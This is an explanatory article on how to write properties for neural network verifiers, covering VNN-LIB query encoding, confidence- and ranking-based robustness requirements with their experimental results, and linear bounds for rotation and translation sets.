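# Writing properties beyond norm-ball robustness for neural network verifiers, and why it takes an expert

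## What does a neural network verifier check, and what must someone write for it?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network meets a requirement, called a property, on every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Given a network and a property, the verifier proves the property, returns an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. More than a dozen verifiers exist, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared them since 2020.

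Before a verifier can check a property, someone has to write it as numerical constraints. This is routine for the property that an image's label should not change when its pixel values change slightly, but most other properties take specialist work.

People can sometimes prove that ordinary software is fully correct. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short routine computed the factorial function, which was possible because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls full correctness an unrealistic demand for deep learning. Nobody can define mathematically what makes something a picture of a cat, which is why people train a network on examples. They can still state narrower requirements, each covering one aspect of the network's behaviour, but they have to choose which ones because they can't write down everything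 they want.

### The verification problem

For a verifier, a network is a function f that takes a list of m real numbers and returns a list of n real numbers. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier returns one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The most common is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

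A property then has two parts. The precondition P describes the inputs that the property covers, and the postcondition Q describes what must hold of the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the verification problem in one line:

> for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. One is enough to refute the property.

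*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from adaptive cruise control. The network receives the car's own speed, the relative speed of another car and the distance between them, and it returns an acceleration. P confines the three inputs to the ranges 0 to 50, −50 to 50 and 0 to 150. Q confines the acceleration to the range −3 to 1, but the sentence explaining the formula gives the range as −1 to 3. The slip is harmless in the paper, but a network that brakes at −2 satisfies the formula and violates the explanation, and a verifier cannot determine which range the engineer meant.

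### Local robustness

Researchers have studied robustness more than any other property. A network is robust if a small change to the input causes no important change in the output. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness around a given point x̂ using two small constants, ε and δ. Whenever x lies within distance ε of x̂, f(x) must lie within distance δ of f(x̂). Albarghouthi uses a coarser condition for classifiers, which is that the predicted class stays the same. If the winning class leads by more than 2δ at x̂ and no score moves by more than δ, the prediction cannot change. Below, "local robustness" means Albarghouthi's condition.

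The point x̂ is the seed input, and the set of all inputs within distance ε of it is a norm ball. Its shape depends on how one measures distance. The usual measure is the largest change to any single coordinate, written ℓ∞, which makes the ball a box in which each coordinate ranges independently from its seed value minus ε to its seed value plus ε. The box is convenient because most verifiers expect linear constraints, and two linear inequalities per coordinate describe it completely. Euclidean distance gives a round ball, whose description requires squared terms. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute changes, and *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) expresses it in linear arithmetic by introducing an extra variable for every coordinate.

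Local robustness is appealing partly because it requires no knowledge of the task. Networks also fail it in ways that matter; Albarghouthi cites work in which light vandalism to a stop sign made a vehicle's vision system miss the sign. But the guarantee covers only one box around one seed, and it can hold even if the network misclassifies the seed. Nobody has a formula for the set of realistic images, so people who want a broader claim usually repeat the check around each image in a dataset.

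A network with two inputs and three classes is small enough to follow by hand. Let a, b and c be its hidden values:

```
a  = ReLU(x0 - x1)
b  = ReLU(x1 - x0)
c  = ReLU(x0 + x1)

y0 = c - 0.5      score of class 1
y1 = a + b        score of class 2
y2 = c - 1        score of class 3
```

Take the seed (0.5, 0.5). There a and b are 0 and c is 1, so the scores are 0.5, 0 and 0, and class 1 wins. With ε = 0.1, local robustness around this seed becomes:

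- P: 0.4 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.6 and 0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6
- Q: y0 > y1 and y0 > y2

### How a verifier reaches an answer

Most verifiers begin by computing bounds layer by layer. If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a and b each lie between 0 and 0.2. The sum c lies between 0.8 and 1.2. From these ranges the verifier computes scores of 0.3 to 0.7 for class 1, 0 to 0.4 for class 2 and −0.2 to 0.2 for class 3. Class 3 always scores below class 1, since its maximum of 0.2 is below class 1's minimum of 0.3. Class 2 might not, since its maximum is 0.4. The bounds are too loose because they allow a and b to reach 0.2 together, although one of the two is always zero. So the verifier splits the problem into two cases. When x0 is at least x1, b is 0 and class 2 scores at most 0.2. When x0 is smaller, a is 0 and the same limit applies. Class 1 scores highest in both cases,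 which completes the proof.

Class 1's lead over class 2 is 0.5 less than twice the smaller input, so the network is robust around this seed exactly when ε is below 0.25. At ε = 0.3, a verifier could return the input (0.5, 0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.3 and class 2 wins.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. A tool that only pushed interval bounds through the small network would be sound but incomplete, because at ε = 0.1 it would return "unknown" for a true property. Albarghouthi's textbook divides the field along this line, into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which approximate. Soundness is limited in practice because, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, verifiers often assume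 exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds.

Splitting accounts for most of the computation time. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it returns zero), the whole network is linear, and finding a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But N undecided ReLUs have up to 2^N combinations of states. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) use the reduction to a linear program to prove that the search for a counterexample is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They also repair an earlier proof, by Katz and colleagues, that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is also at least as hard as any other problem in NP. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

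NP-completeness alone does not show that verification takes exponential time. Theorists used to reach that conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several hardness results that had depended on it. The refutation is unlikely to make verifiers faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

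### Writing the query

What the verifier reads is a query, a low-level file of constraints. The standard format is VNN-LIB, which borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, an older language for logic solvers. The network itself sits in a separate file in the ONNX format, so the query contains no description of f. It only names the inputs X_0, X_1 and so on, and the outputs Y_0, Y_1 and so on. Numbering starts at zero, which puts the score of class 1 in Y_0. In VNN-LIB 1.0 the example looks like this:

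```
; the two inputs
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
; the scores of classes 1, 2 and 3
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

; P: both inputs within 0.1 of 0.5
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))

; not Q: class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as class 1
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
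```

The last line states the opposite of what the writer wants to be true. A solver for this kind of file looks for one set of values that makes all the assertions true at once, and it has no command for "for all". The writer therefore has to restate "every input in the box satisfies Q" as "no input in the box violates Q" and describe a violation in the file. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, and if it finds none, the property holds. Cordeiro and colleagues note that VNN-LIB leaves this negation to the writer.

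Negating Q changes each strict "greater than" to "at most", so a tie counts as a violation, and changes the "and" between the two comparisons to an "or". "Class 1 wins" becomes "class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as class 1".

Both steps are easy to get wrong, and neither mistake produces an error message. Suppose the writer forgets to negate and asserts that Y_0 is greater than both rivals. The seed itself satisfies this assertion, so the solver soon finds a solution and a robust network appears to fail. Worse, a network that misclassified every point in the box would appear to pass, because the solver would find no solution. If the writer instead negates the comparisons but keeps the "and", the verifier can miss real counterexamples. In the small network, class 3 always trails class 1 by 0.5, so no input can satisfy both comparisons, and the verifier would report robustness at ε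 = 0.3, where the property is false.

Published explanations of the format also differ on whether an output constraint describes the required behavior or a failure. The guide to *TorchVNNLIB*, a tool for loading these files, explains the example assertion Y_0 ≥ Y_1 as a condition that must hold for every input in the box. Demarchi and colleagues, who proposed the standard, likewise call output constraints "safe zones". Under the counterexample reading, the assertion Y_0 ≥ Y_1 would instead describe the failure. VNN-LIB 1.0 has no formal semantics to settle this, which is one of several defects that version 2.0 is meant to fix.

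The property is violated if class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as class 1, but verifiers often do not support disjunction ("or"), according to the documentation of Vehicle, a language and tool that generates queries from higher-level specifications. For a verifier without that support, the writer has to produce two files with the same input bounds, one asserting that class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 and the other asserting the same of class 3. The property holds only if neither file has a solution.

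A 28 by 28 image needs the same kind of text, but more of it. Its 784 pixels need 1,568 input bounds, and with ten classes the final assertion has nine alternatives. With one declaration or assertion per line, the file has 2,363 lines, which is consistent with the "couple of thousand" that Cordeiro and colleagues give for a property that takes one line of mathematics. The only complication is that the bounds must stay within the range of valid pixel values. A nearly black pixel with the value 0.03 should get the bounds 0 and 0.13, because a lower bound of −0.07 would admit images that cannot exist.

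A short script generates such a file from the seed, the label and ε, so no one has to write it by hand. The same script works for other images and classifiers.

### When the script no longer works

A property is non-standard when that script would produce the wrong file. This can happen when the set of inputs is not a box around a seed. Albarghouthi's introductory example is a borderline case, because he describes the property as robustness to a change in brightness but writes it as a box in which each pixel moves independently by up to 0.1. A real change in brightness moves all the pixels together. In the two-input example, it would cover only the diagonal from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6), and a counterexample elsewhere in the square would not correspond to any change in brightness. Rotating an image or replacing a word with a synonym gives sets even less like a box.

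Other properties change the output condition. A user may care only about high-confidence predictions, or may want to limit a score instead of comparing it with the other scores. One well-known property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away. That network recommends the action with the lowest score, so a writer who copied the classifier template would get the comparison backwards.

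Some properties, called hyperproperties, relate two or more runs of a network and have no seed. Bollig's fairness formula, for example, requires the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. Both applicants vary, so there is no fixed label to compare against. Checking that a smaller network gives the same answers as the large one it replaces raises a similar difficulty, because the property involves two networks and a VNN-LIB 1.0 query can refer to only one.

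The last difficulty is that some properties depend on a concept nobody has a formula for. "If there is an obstacle to the right, do not move right" is easy to write when the robot's controller receives the obstacle's position as a number. When the controller receives a camera image, the precondition would have to define what an obstacle looks like in pixels, which is the problem the network was trained to solve.

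Albarghouthi says that he and a number of other researchers argue that specification is harder than verification, because the hard part is asking the right questions. Vehicle's documentation describes queries as "very difficult to write or read" and notes that a single property often requires many of them.

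## How is a requirement on confidence or class ranking encoded?

The smallest change from local robustness keeps the box around the seed, and so the script's input constraints, and changes only the output constraints. A user may tolerate mistakes that the network makes with low confidence, require that its confidence stay high, or require only that the correct class stay in the top two. These output constraints are harder to encode because confidence is not a linear function of the logits and some of the conditions mix "and" with "or".

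Confidence here means the softmax probability. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so with m classes the confidence in class t, in percent, is:

> Conf(y, t) = 100 · e^(y_t) / (e^(y_1) + … + e^(y_m))

In the three-class network above, the scores at the seed are 0.5, 0 and 0, which gives class 1 a confidence of 45%. At the counterexample (0.5, 0.2), the network predicts class 2 with 41% confidence, against 37% for class 1. This violates local robustness just as a wrong answer with 99% confidence would.

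A domain expert would not count some reported counterexamples as violations, such as a handwritten 0 that the perturbation has made look like a 6. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues call these "false positives" in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. In his doctoral thesis, *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (2026), Afzal checked the 695 counterexamples for one small digit classifier by hand. He counted 79 false positives, or 11%, although the thesis prints the rate as 12.86%. He reduced the rate to 3.22% by using a panel of other networks to determine the acceptable labels for each image. This method does not use confidence, so the result supports looser definitions of robustness in general but not a confidence threshold in particular.

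### Four requirements

Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025) give the fullest treatment of such conditions in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*. They define three requirements on confidence and a family of requirements based on class ranking. Each applies to every input in the norm ball around a seed.

**Relaxed robustness** lets the network change the seed's class only if its confidence is below a threshold τ. In one example, a network classifies a photograph as a horse with 85.64% confidence. A perturbation of at most 16/255 per pixel changes the classification to "deer" with 24.13% confidence, while "horse" gets 20.42%. The image fails local robustness but passes relaxed robustness at τ = 80.

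**Strong robustness** has two thresholds. If the confidence at the seed is at least τ1, every input in the ball must keep the seed's class with a confidence above τ2. This rules out a collapse in confidence even when the class stays the same, as when the confidence for a ship drops from 96.17% to 22.21%. It requires nothing around a seed whose confidence is below τ1. An earlier definition by Casadio and colleagues put the threshold on the logit. Afzal prefers confidence because a logit can take any value, which makes it hard to pick a sensible threshold.

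**Smoothness** requires that the confidence in the seed's class neither rise nor fall by more than τ percentage points from its value at the seed. For one truck image, perturbations could move this confidence from 51.04% up to 96.57% or down to 3.7%. Smoothness can still allow the label to change, because confidence in the seed's class can fall from 51% to 45% while confidence in another class rises to 48%.

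**Top-k robustness**, which Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson introduced in 2021, requires the k highest-scoring classes to remain the same set, in any order. With k = 2, if an image's top two classes are 7 and 9, either may rank first. But a change in second place is a violation if the winner stays the same, so top-2 robustness is neither weaker nor stronger than local robustness. They also defined two looser versions. Relaxed top-k robustness requires only that the sets match for some k up to a limit K. Affinity robustness also requires the matching set to lie within a group of classes that the user has declared interchangeable, such as deer, dog and horse.

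Afzal works out which requirements imply which. Strong robustness implies local robustness if the seed's confidence is at least τ1. Local robustness implies relaxed robustness and, if every class belongs to some group, affinity robustness. Affinity robustness implies relaxed top-k robustness. A proof of local robustness therefore also establishes relaxed, affinity and relaxed top-k robustness without another query.

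### Why users cannot simply hand these conditions to a verifier

VNN-LIB is not the obstacle once the conditions are linear, because the format allows any combination of "and" and "or" over linear constraints. According to Afzal and colleagues, however, most leading verifiers are optimized for output conditions that are all "and" or all "or". They give five reasons why mixed conditions cause trouble:

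1. Extending a verifier such as αβ-CROWN, which won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, requires a deep understanding of its code.
2. Some commercial verifiers do not publish their code.
3. Even with the code, adapting it to each new form of property takes time and invites errors.
4. Constraint-based tools such as Marabou accept these conditions directly, but they tie the user to one solver, and to its limits on network size.
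5. Verifiers find many counterexamples by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most increases the violation. Complicated conditions do not always give this method a single quantity to increase.

Splitting the query into one file per alternative helps only when the bad condition is an "or" of "and"s. For relaxed top-k robustness, the bad condition is an "and" of "or"s. With ten classes and K = 2, a violation means that the top class has changed (any of nine comparisons) *and* the top pair has changed (any of 16). Rewriting this as separate alternatives produces 9 × 16 = 144 alternatives, and K = 3 produces 3,024.

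### From softmax to linear constraints

Confidence was already an obstacle before nesting became one. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) observed that nearly all earlier work assumed a linear condition on the outputs, and they studied three properties that are not linear. The first limits the expected "semantic distance" between the predicted and the true label, because in a self-driving car, mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable but mistaking a tree for a car is not. The second requires that a network simulating a damped pendulum never predict a gain in energy, which is a quadratic condition on inputs and outputs together. The third requires that a system that adds up handwritten digits have a small expected error in the sum.

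For the semantic distance, let d_j be the distance from the true label to label j and let ε be the limit on the expected distance (not the radius of a ball). Multiplying through by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, removes the fraction:

> Σ_j e^(y_j) · (d_j − ε) ≤ 0

To handle the remaining exponentials, Qin and colleagues used known bounds on each logit y. Between those bounds, the curve e^y lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. They replaced the curve with the whole region between it and the line. This region is convex, meaning it has no dents, so it suits convex optimization, which computers can do reliably. They then maximized the left-hand side over this enlarged set. A negative maximum proves the property, but a positive one is inconclusive because it may occur at a point the network cannot produce.

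That approach builds the property into the verification algorithm. In 2023, Dennis Wei and colleagues published upper and lower bounds on softmax, also for convex optimization. Afzal and colleagues instead reduced each confidence threshold to linear comparisons that an ordinary verifier can use. Their method is easier to reuse, but it limits the confidence in one class, so it does not cover the 2019 paper's semantic distance, which is a weighted sum over all classes.

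The reduction depends on the lead of the winning class, meaning its logit minus the runner-up's. Because softmax is built from exponentials, a lead of g makes the winner e^g times as probable as the runner-up. The lead does not fix the confidence, which also depends on how much probability the remaining classes hold, but it does confine it:

> 100 / (1 + (m − 1)·e^(−g)) ≤ confidence ≤ 100 / (1 + e^(−g))

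The upper limit describes two classes sharing all the probability. The lower limit describes every other class tying with the runner-up.

For relaxed robustness with a threshold τ of at least 50, Afzal and colleagues set the upper limit equal to τ and solve for the lead:

> δ = −ln(100/τ − 1)

Any answer with a lead below δ has a confidence below τ. An input is therefore bad if some class other than the seed's beats every other class by at least δ. At τ = 80, δ is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39, so the wrong class must be at least four times as probable as each other class. With ten classes, the condition has nine alternatives, each made up of nine linear comparisons.

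If the verifier finds no bad input, the network gives no wrong answer with confidence above 80% anywhere in the ball. But if the verifier reports a counterexample, the network's confidence in the wrong answer may be far below 80%. Suppose a wrong class has probability 4/13 and the other nine classes have 1/13 each. The verifier reports a counterexample because the wrong class is four times as probable as each of the others, but the network's confidence in it is only 31%.

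The asymmetry arises because no single δ corresponds exactly to 80% confidence. With ten classes, a lead below 1.39 guarantees a confidence under 80%, and a lead above 3.58 guarantees one over 80%. A lead between them could give a confidence above or below 80%. Setting δ to 3.58 would make every counterexample genuine, but a proof would still allow wrong answers with up to 97% confidence. Afzal and colleagues choose 1.39 to keep proofs trustworthy. A user can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it and reading off the confidence. If that is 31%, the counterexample doesn't violate the property, but the user still has no proof that the property holds.

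How much a counterexample guarantees depends on the threshold and on the number of classes, as their formula gives it:

| Threshold τ | Lead δ | Least confidence of a counterexample, 10 classes | 43 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 14% | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 31% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 50% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 68% | 31% | 1.9% |

The three-class network shows the effect on a small scale. At ε = 0.3, the most confident wrong answer anywhere in the box has 41%, so relaxed robustness at τ = 50 is true. But δ is 0 at that threshold, and class 2 leads by 0.1 at (0.5, 0.2), so the verifier would report a counterexample. At τ = 60 the required lead rises to 0.405 and the proof goes through. The output part of that query is:

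```
; not Q: class 2 or class 3 beats both rivals by 0.4054
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_1 (+ Y_0 0.4054)) (>= Y_1 (+ Y_2 0.4054)))
  (and (>= Y_2 (+ Y_0 0.4054)) (>= Y_2 (+ Y_1 0.4054)))))
```

The exact value of δ is 0.40546…, and the writer has to round it down, because rounding up would leave a small set of inputs that the proof does not cover.

Strong robustness needs a guarantee in the other direction, that the confidence stays above τ2. The writer therefore uses the lower limit, which gives δ = −ln((100/τ2 − 1)/(m − 1)). The seed's class must then beat every other class by more than δ. The negation of this requirement is an "or" with the same shape as in local robustness, with a margin added. The approximation also errs in the other direction. With ten classes and τ2 = 30, δ is 1.35, and the verifier may report a "collapse" in confidence at an input where the network is still 79% confident.

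Smoothness combines an upper and a lower threshold, and here the approximation can fail altogether. With ten classes, a seed at 51% confidence and a tolerance of 10 points, the lead must stay under 0.45 to guarantee a confidence below 61% and exceed 1.83 to guarantee one above 41%. No lead can meet both conditions, so even the unperturbed seed counts as a counterexample. The formula also fails when the seed's confidence plus the tolerance exceeds 100%, because it then contains the logarithm of a negative number. The writer has to notice that the upper threshold is unreachable and drop it. Both problems follow from the published formulas, but the one-line definition of smoothness doesn't show them.

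### Folding "and" and "or" into the network

Even when the comparisons are linear, they are still nested. Afzal and colleagues remove the nesting by changing the network instead of the verifier. They append a few layers that use the logits to compute a single number, which shows whether the bad condition holds. The verifier then receives the longer network and a query with one comparison. The idea comes from the NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues, which builds logical formulas out of ReLUs.

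For a pure "and", the sum of the ReLUs of several expressions is zero exactly when every expression is at most zero. For a pure "or", the same sum is positive exactly when at least one expression is positive. Combining the two is harder, because a low value means "true" after an "and" and a high value means "true" after an "or". The construction therefore subtracts each value from a constant before passing it on, which turns low into high. The user chooses a small positive number η to separate true from false at every level.

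Their worked example has η = 0.2 and this bad condition on three outputs:

> (y1 + y2 ≤ 0 and y2 ≤ 0) or (y1 − y3 ≤ 0 and y3 ≤ 2)

The added layers first turn each comparison into a number that is at least 0.2 exactly when the comparison is true. For y2 ≤ 0, that number is 0.2 − y2. Each "and" subtracts its two numbers from 0.3, applies ReLU and adds the results. A true comparison contributes at most 0.1, so if both are true the total is at most 0.2. The "or" subtracts the two totals from 0.4, applies ReLU and adds again. A true "and" contributes at least 0.2, so whenever the bad condition holds, the final output is at least 0.2. The following table works through two sets of outputs:

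| Step | y = (−1, 0, 3) | y = (−1, 0.05, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| y1 + y2 ≤ 0, as 0.2 − (y1 + y2) | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| y2 ≤ 0, as 0.2 − y2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| y1 − y3 ≤ 0, as 0.2 − (y1 − y3) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| y3 ≤ 2, as 2.2 − y3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| First "and" | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Second "and" | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| "Or" (final output) | 0.3 | 0.25 |

In the first column, y1 + y2 is −1 and y2 is 0, so the first alternative is true and the bad condition holds. The output of 0.3 is correctly above η. In the second column, y2 is 0.05, so the first alternative narrowly fails, and y3 is too large for the second. The bad condition is false, but the output is 0.25, so a verifier would wrongly report this input as a counterexample.

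The error never invalidates a proof, because if the output stays below η on the whole input set, the bad condition never holds there. If the output reaches η, the condition may hold or narrowly fail to hold. For a bad condition that is an "or" of "and"s, Afzal and colleagues prove that any reported input satisfies a loosened version in which each expression may exceed its limit by up to 2η. Their proof gives a slightly tighter bound, (2 − 1/k − 1/l)η for k alternatives of l comparisons each, which is 0.2 in the example. They state that a similar bound holds for an "and" of "or"s, the form required for relaxed top-k robustness.

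A smaller η means fewer false alarms, but it cannot be zero. The final output is a sum of ReLUs and is never negative, so with η = 0 every input would count as a counterexample, as Afzal points out. The solver's numerical precision also sets a lower limit on η. The experiments use 0.0001, so any comparison of logits is off by at most 0.0002. A revised version of the paper, *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025), reports no erroneous counterexamples from this encoding in the experiments. The added layers are therefore a minor source of error compared with the step from softmax to leads, which can turn 80% into 31%.

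The added layers are also small compared with the network. Relaxed robustness with ten classes takes 90 extra ReLUs, 81 for the comparisons and nine for the alternatives, while the smallest network in the experiments has 512. The output part of the query shrinks to a single line asserting that Y_0 is at least 0.0001. However, the property is now encoded in the weights of an ONNX file, where a reviewer cannot easily read or check it.

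### What the experiments found

Afzal and colleagues evaluated 8,870 benchmarks on 15 networks from the verification competitions of 2021 to 2024. Three small networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, eight classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, and three classify German traffic signs. The largest, VGG-16, classifies ImageNet photographs and has 138 million parameters. The paper lists only 458 pairs of a network and an input region, so the total presumably counts each pair many times, under different requirements and thresholds.

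To test whether the added layers help, the researchers also encoded the conditions directly in Marabou through its Python interface. They made this comparison only on MNIST, because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger benchmarks. Marabou did better with the added layers than with the direct encoding, but this result comes from one solver on three small networks. αβ-CROWN with the added layers did best of all. Because it has no interface for writing such conditions directly, its result can't isolate the effect of the encoding. The result mostly shows that αβ-CROWN is a stronger verifier than Marabou, though it needs the added layers to handle these conditions.

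As expected, the verifier proved more cases of relaxed robustness and found fewer counterexamples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the confidence threshold τ rose from 60% to 95%. On MNIST, no query timed out once τ passed 80%. This success may be less impressive than it looks, because a network that rarely reaches 80% confidence passes a test that forbids only mistakes above 80%. Confidence was below 57% at every MNIST seed and about 23% at the two seeds shown in the paper. These low figures may reflect the scale of the network's outputs rather than uncertainty about the digit, since softmax gives 23.2% confidence when a network outputs 1 for the right class and 0 for the other nine.

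The traffic-sign networks had the opposite problem. Their confidence at every seed was 100%, and αβ-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 benchmarks at every threshold, even 98%. The other three timed out. The confidence requirement excluded hesitant mistakes, so the counterexamples found were dangerous ones. In one, a perturbation of 5/255 made a network classify an 80 km/h speed-limit sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence.

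The smoothness results show that the traffic-sign networks are highly unsmooth, but they don't establish this for MNIST. Afzal and colleagues draw that conclusion for both because almost 99% of the benchmarks violated the smoothness property. For the traffic signs, a confident wrong answer means that the confidence in the right class has collapsed from 100%. For MNIST, if the implementation matches the published formulas, a seed with 23% confidence counts as a violation at tolerances of 10 and 25 points even when no pixel has changed.

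The method ran on the largest network, but αβ-CROWN timed out on 11 of the 18 ImageNet benchmarks when checking local robustness. It proved robustness for six and refuted it for one. The same 11 benchmarks also timed out at every confidence threshold.

The ranking requirements were harder than local robustness. The researchers left out the traffic signs, where one class takes all the confidence, and used k = 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The share of each outcome, in percent, was:

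| Requirement | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 71.65 | 15.70 | 12.66 |
| Top-k | 54.49 | 13.39 | 32.12 |
| Relaxed top-k | 58.48 | 9.37 | 32.15 |
| Affinity | 58.99 | 11.39 | 29.62 |

The whole increase in timeouts came from CIFAR-10, where the rate rose from 13.44% to between 37% and 41%, while the rate fell on the small MNIST networks. Afzal and colleagues suggest that nesting "and" and "or" makes the search harder. That cannot be the full explanation, because plain top-k robustness needs only 16 comparisons joined by "or" and timed out just as often.

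Some of these timeouts were avoidable. Every benchmark that satisfies local robustness also satisfies relaxed top-k robustness, so at least 71.65% of the 395 benchmarks have the looser property, but αβ-CROWN proved it for only 58.48%. It therefore failed to prove about 52 true statements. Someone who knew this implication could have proved them by running the ordinary robustness query first.

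## How are rotation, blur and changes of wording turned into sets of inputs?

Requirements about rotation, blur or paraphrase use the same output constraints as local robustness, but they replace the box around the seed with the set of its rotated, blurred or reworded versions. Someone has to describe that set in a form that a verifier can process.

### Why a larger norm ball does not help

Suppose the left half of a 28 by 28 image is black (0) and the right half is white (1). Moving the edge one pixel to the left changes the 28 pixels in one column from 0 to 1. The largest change is 1, so the smallest L∞ norm ball around the original that contains the shifted image has ε = 1. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so this ball contains every possible image. The network would be robust on this ball only if it gave every image the same label, which no useful classifier does.

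The writer can give each pixel its own bounds instead of using a uniform neighbourhood. Here only 28 pixels need the range 0 to 1, and the other 756 stay fixed. This box is far smaller, but it still contains 2^28 (about 268 million) black-and-white patterns, nearly all of them ragged edges that no shift produces. When an edge moves by a fraction t of a pixel, image software usually sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest original pixels, so all 28 pixels take the same grey value t. The true set is therefore a line segment with one parameter, which separate bounds cannot describe because they let each pixel vary independently.

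### Bounding each pixel by a function of the angle

The remedy is to keep the parameter in the constraints. For a shift of up to one pixel, the constraint p = t describes each of the 28 pixels exactly. For a shift of up to two pixels, the column next to the edge brightens until t reaches 1 and then stays white, so p = min(t, 1). Linear constraints can only enclose this bent curve, and some ways of enclosing it waste less space:

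| Bounds on the pixel | Formula for t from 0 to 2 | Area between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 | 2 |
| One line on each side | t/2 ≤ p ≤ t/2 + 1/2 | 1 |
| Two lines above, one below | t/2 ≤ p ≤ min(t, 1) | 0.5 |
| One line on each side, separately for t up to 1 and t above 1 | p = t, then p = 1 | 0 |

Balunović and colleagues introduced the version with one line on each side in 2019, in a tool called DeepG. Batten, Zheng and colleagues added the version with several lines in 2024, in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*.

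Rotation takes more work because nobody can read the bounds off the curve. Software computes a rotated image backwards, by working out where each new pixel came from. If i and j are a pixel's coordinates measured from the centre and θ is the angle, the value comes from the point

> u = i·cos θ + j·sin θ,  v = −i·sin θ + j·cos θ

in the original image. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software averages the four nearest. As θ grows, the point moves from one group of four pixels to the next, and the pixel's value follows a curve with kinks.

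Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG encloses such a curve. For the lower bound on one pixel, the steps are:

1. Sample some angles in the interval, compute the pixel's value at each, and find the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
2. Derive a limit L on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change as the angle changes. This limit is a Lipschitz constant.
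3. Divide the interval into small pieces and compute the gap at the middle of each. Within a piece of width w, the gap cannot be more than L·w/2 smaller than in the middle. Lower the line by enough to cover the worst case.

Suppose the gap in the middle of a piece is 0.01, L is 0.2 per degree and the piece is 0.1° wide. Each edge is 0.05° from the middle, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the curve never crosses the line in that piece. Without step 3, the line would be a valid bound only at the sampled angles, and the verifier's proof would leave out some rotations.

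The expert's main task is step 2, which requires the derivative of the lookup formula and of the averaging, and a proof that no angle in the interval gives a steeper slope. This is easy to get wrong. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) reimplements the method of Batten and colleagues, corrects the gradients by half a pixel and adds candidate values for L that the earlier version omitted. A missing candidate can make L too small and the pixel bounds invalid without triggering an error message. Cohen and colleagues reuse the earlier code for this step, though the corrections do not show that any published proof is wrong.

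The query also needs a variable for the angle θ, but a VNN-LIB 1.0 file has variables only for the network's inputs and outputs. Durand and colleagues modified the VENUS verifier to make full use of linear constraints on its inputs. Cohen and colleagues instead wrote a custom first layer for the verification library auto_LiRPA.

### What loose bounds cost

Tighter bounds can let a verifier prove many more cases. Batten and colleagues tested VENUS on 50 handwritten digits and a small convolutional network, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. For rotations of up to 10°, VENUS proved 20% of the cases when each side was bounded by one line and 48% when each was bounded by two. For small translations, the rate rose from 0% to 32%. On a network with two layers, the two kinds of bounds gave nearly the same results.

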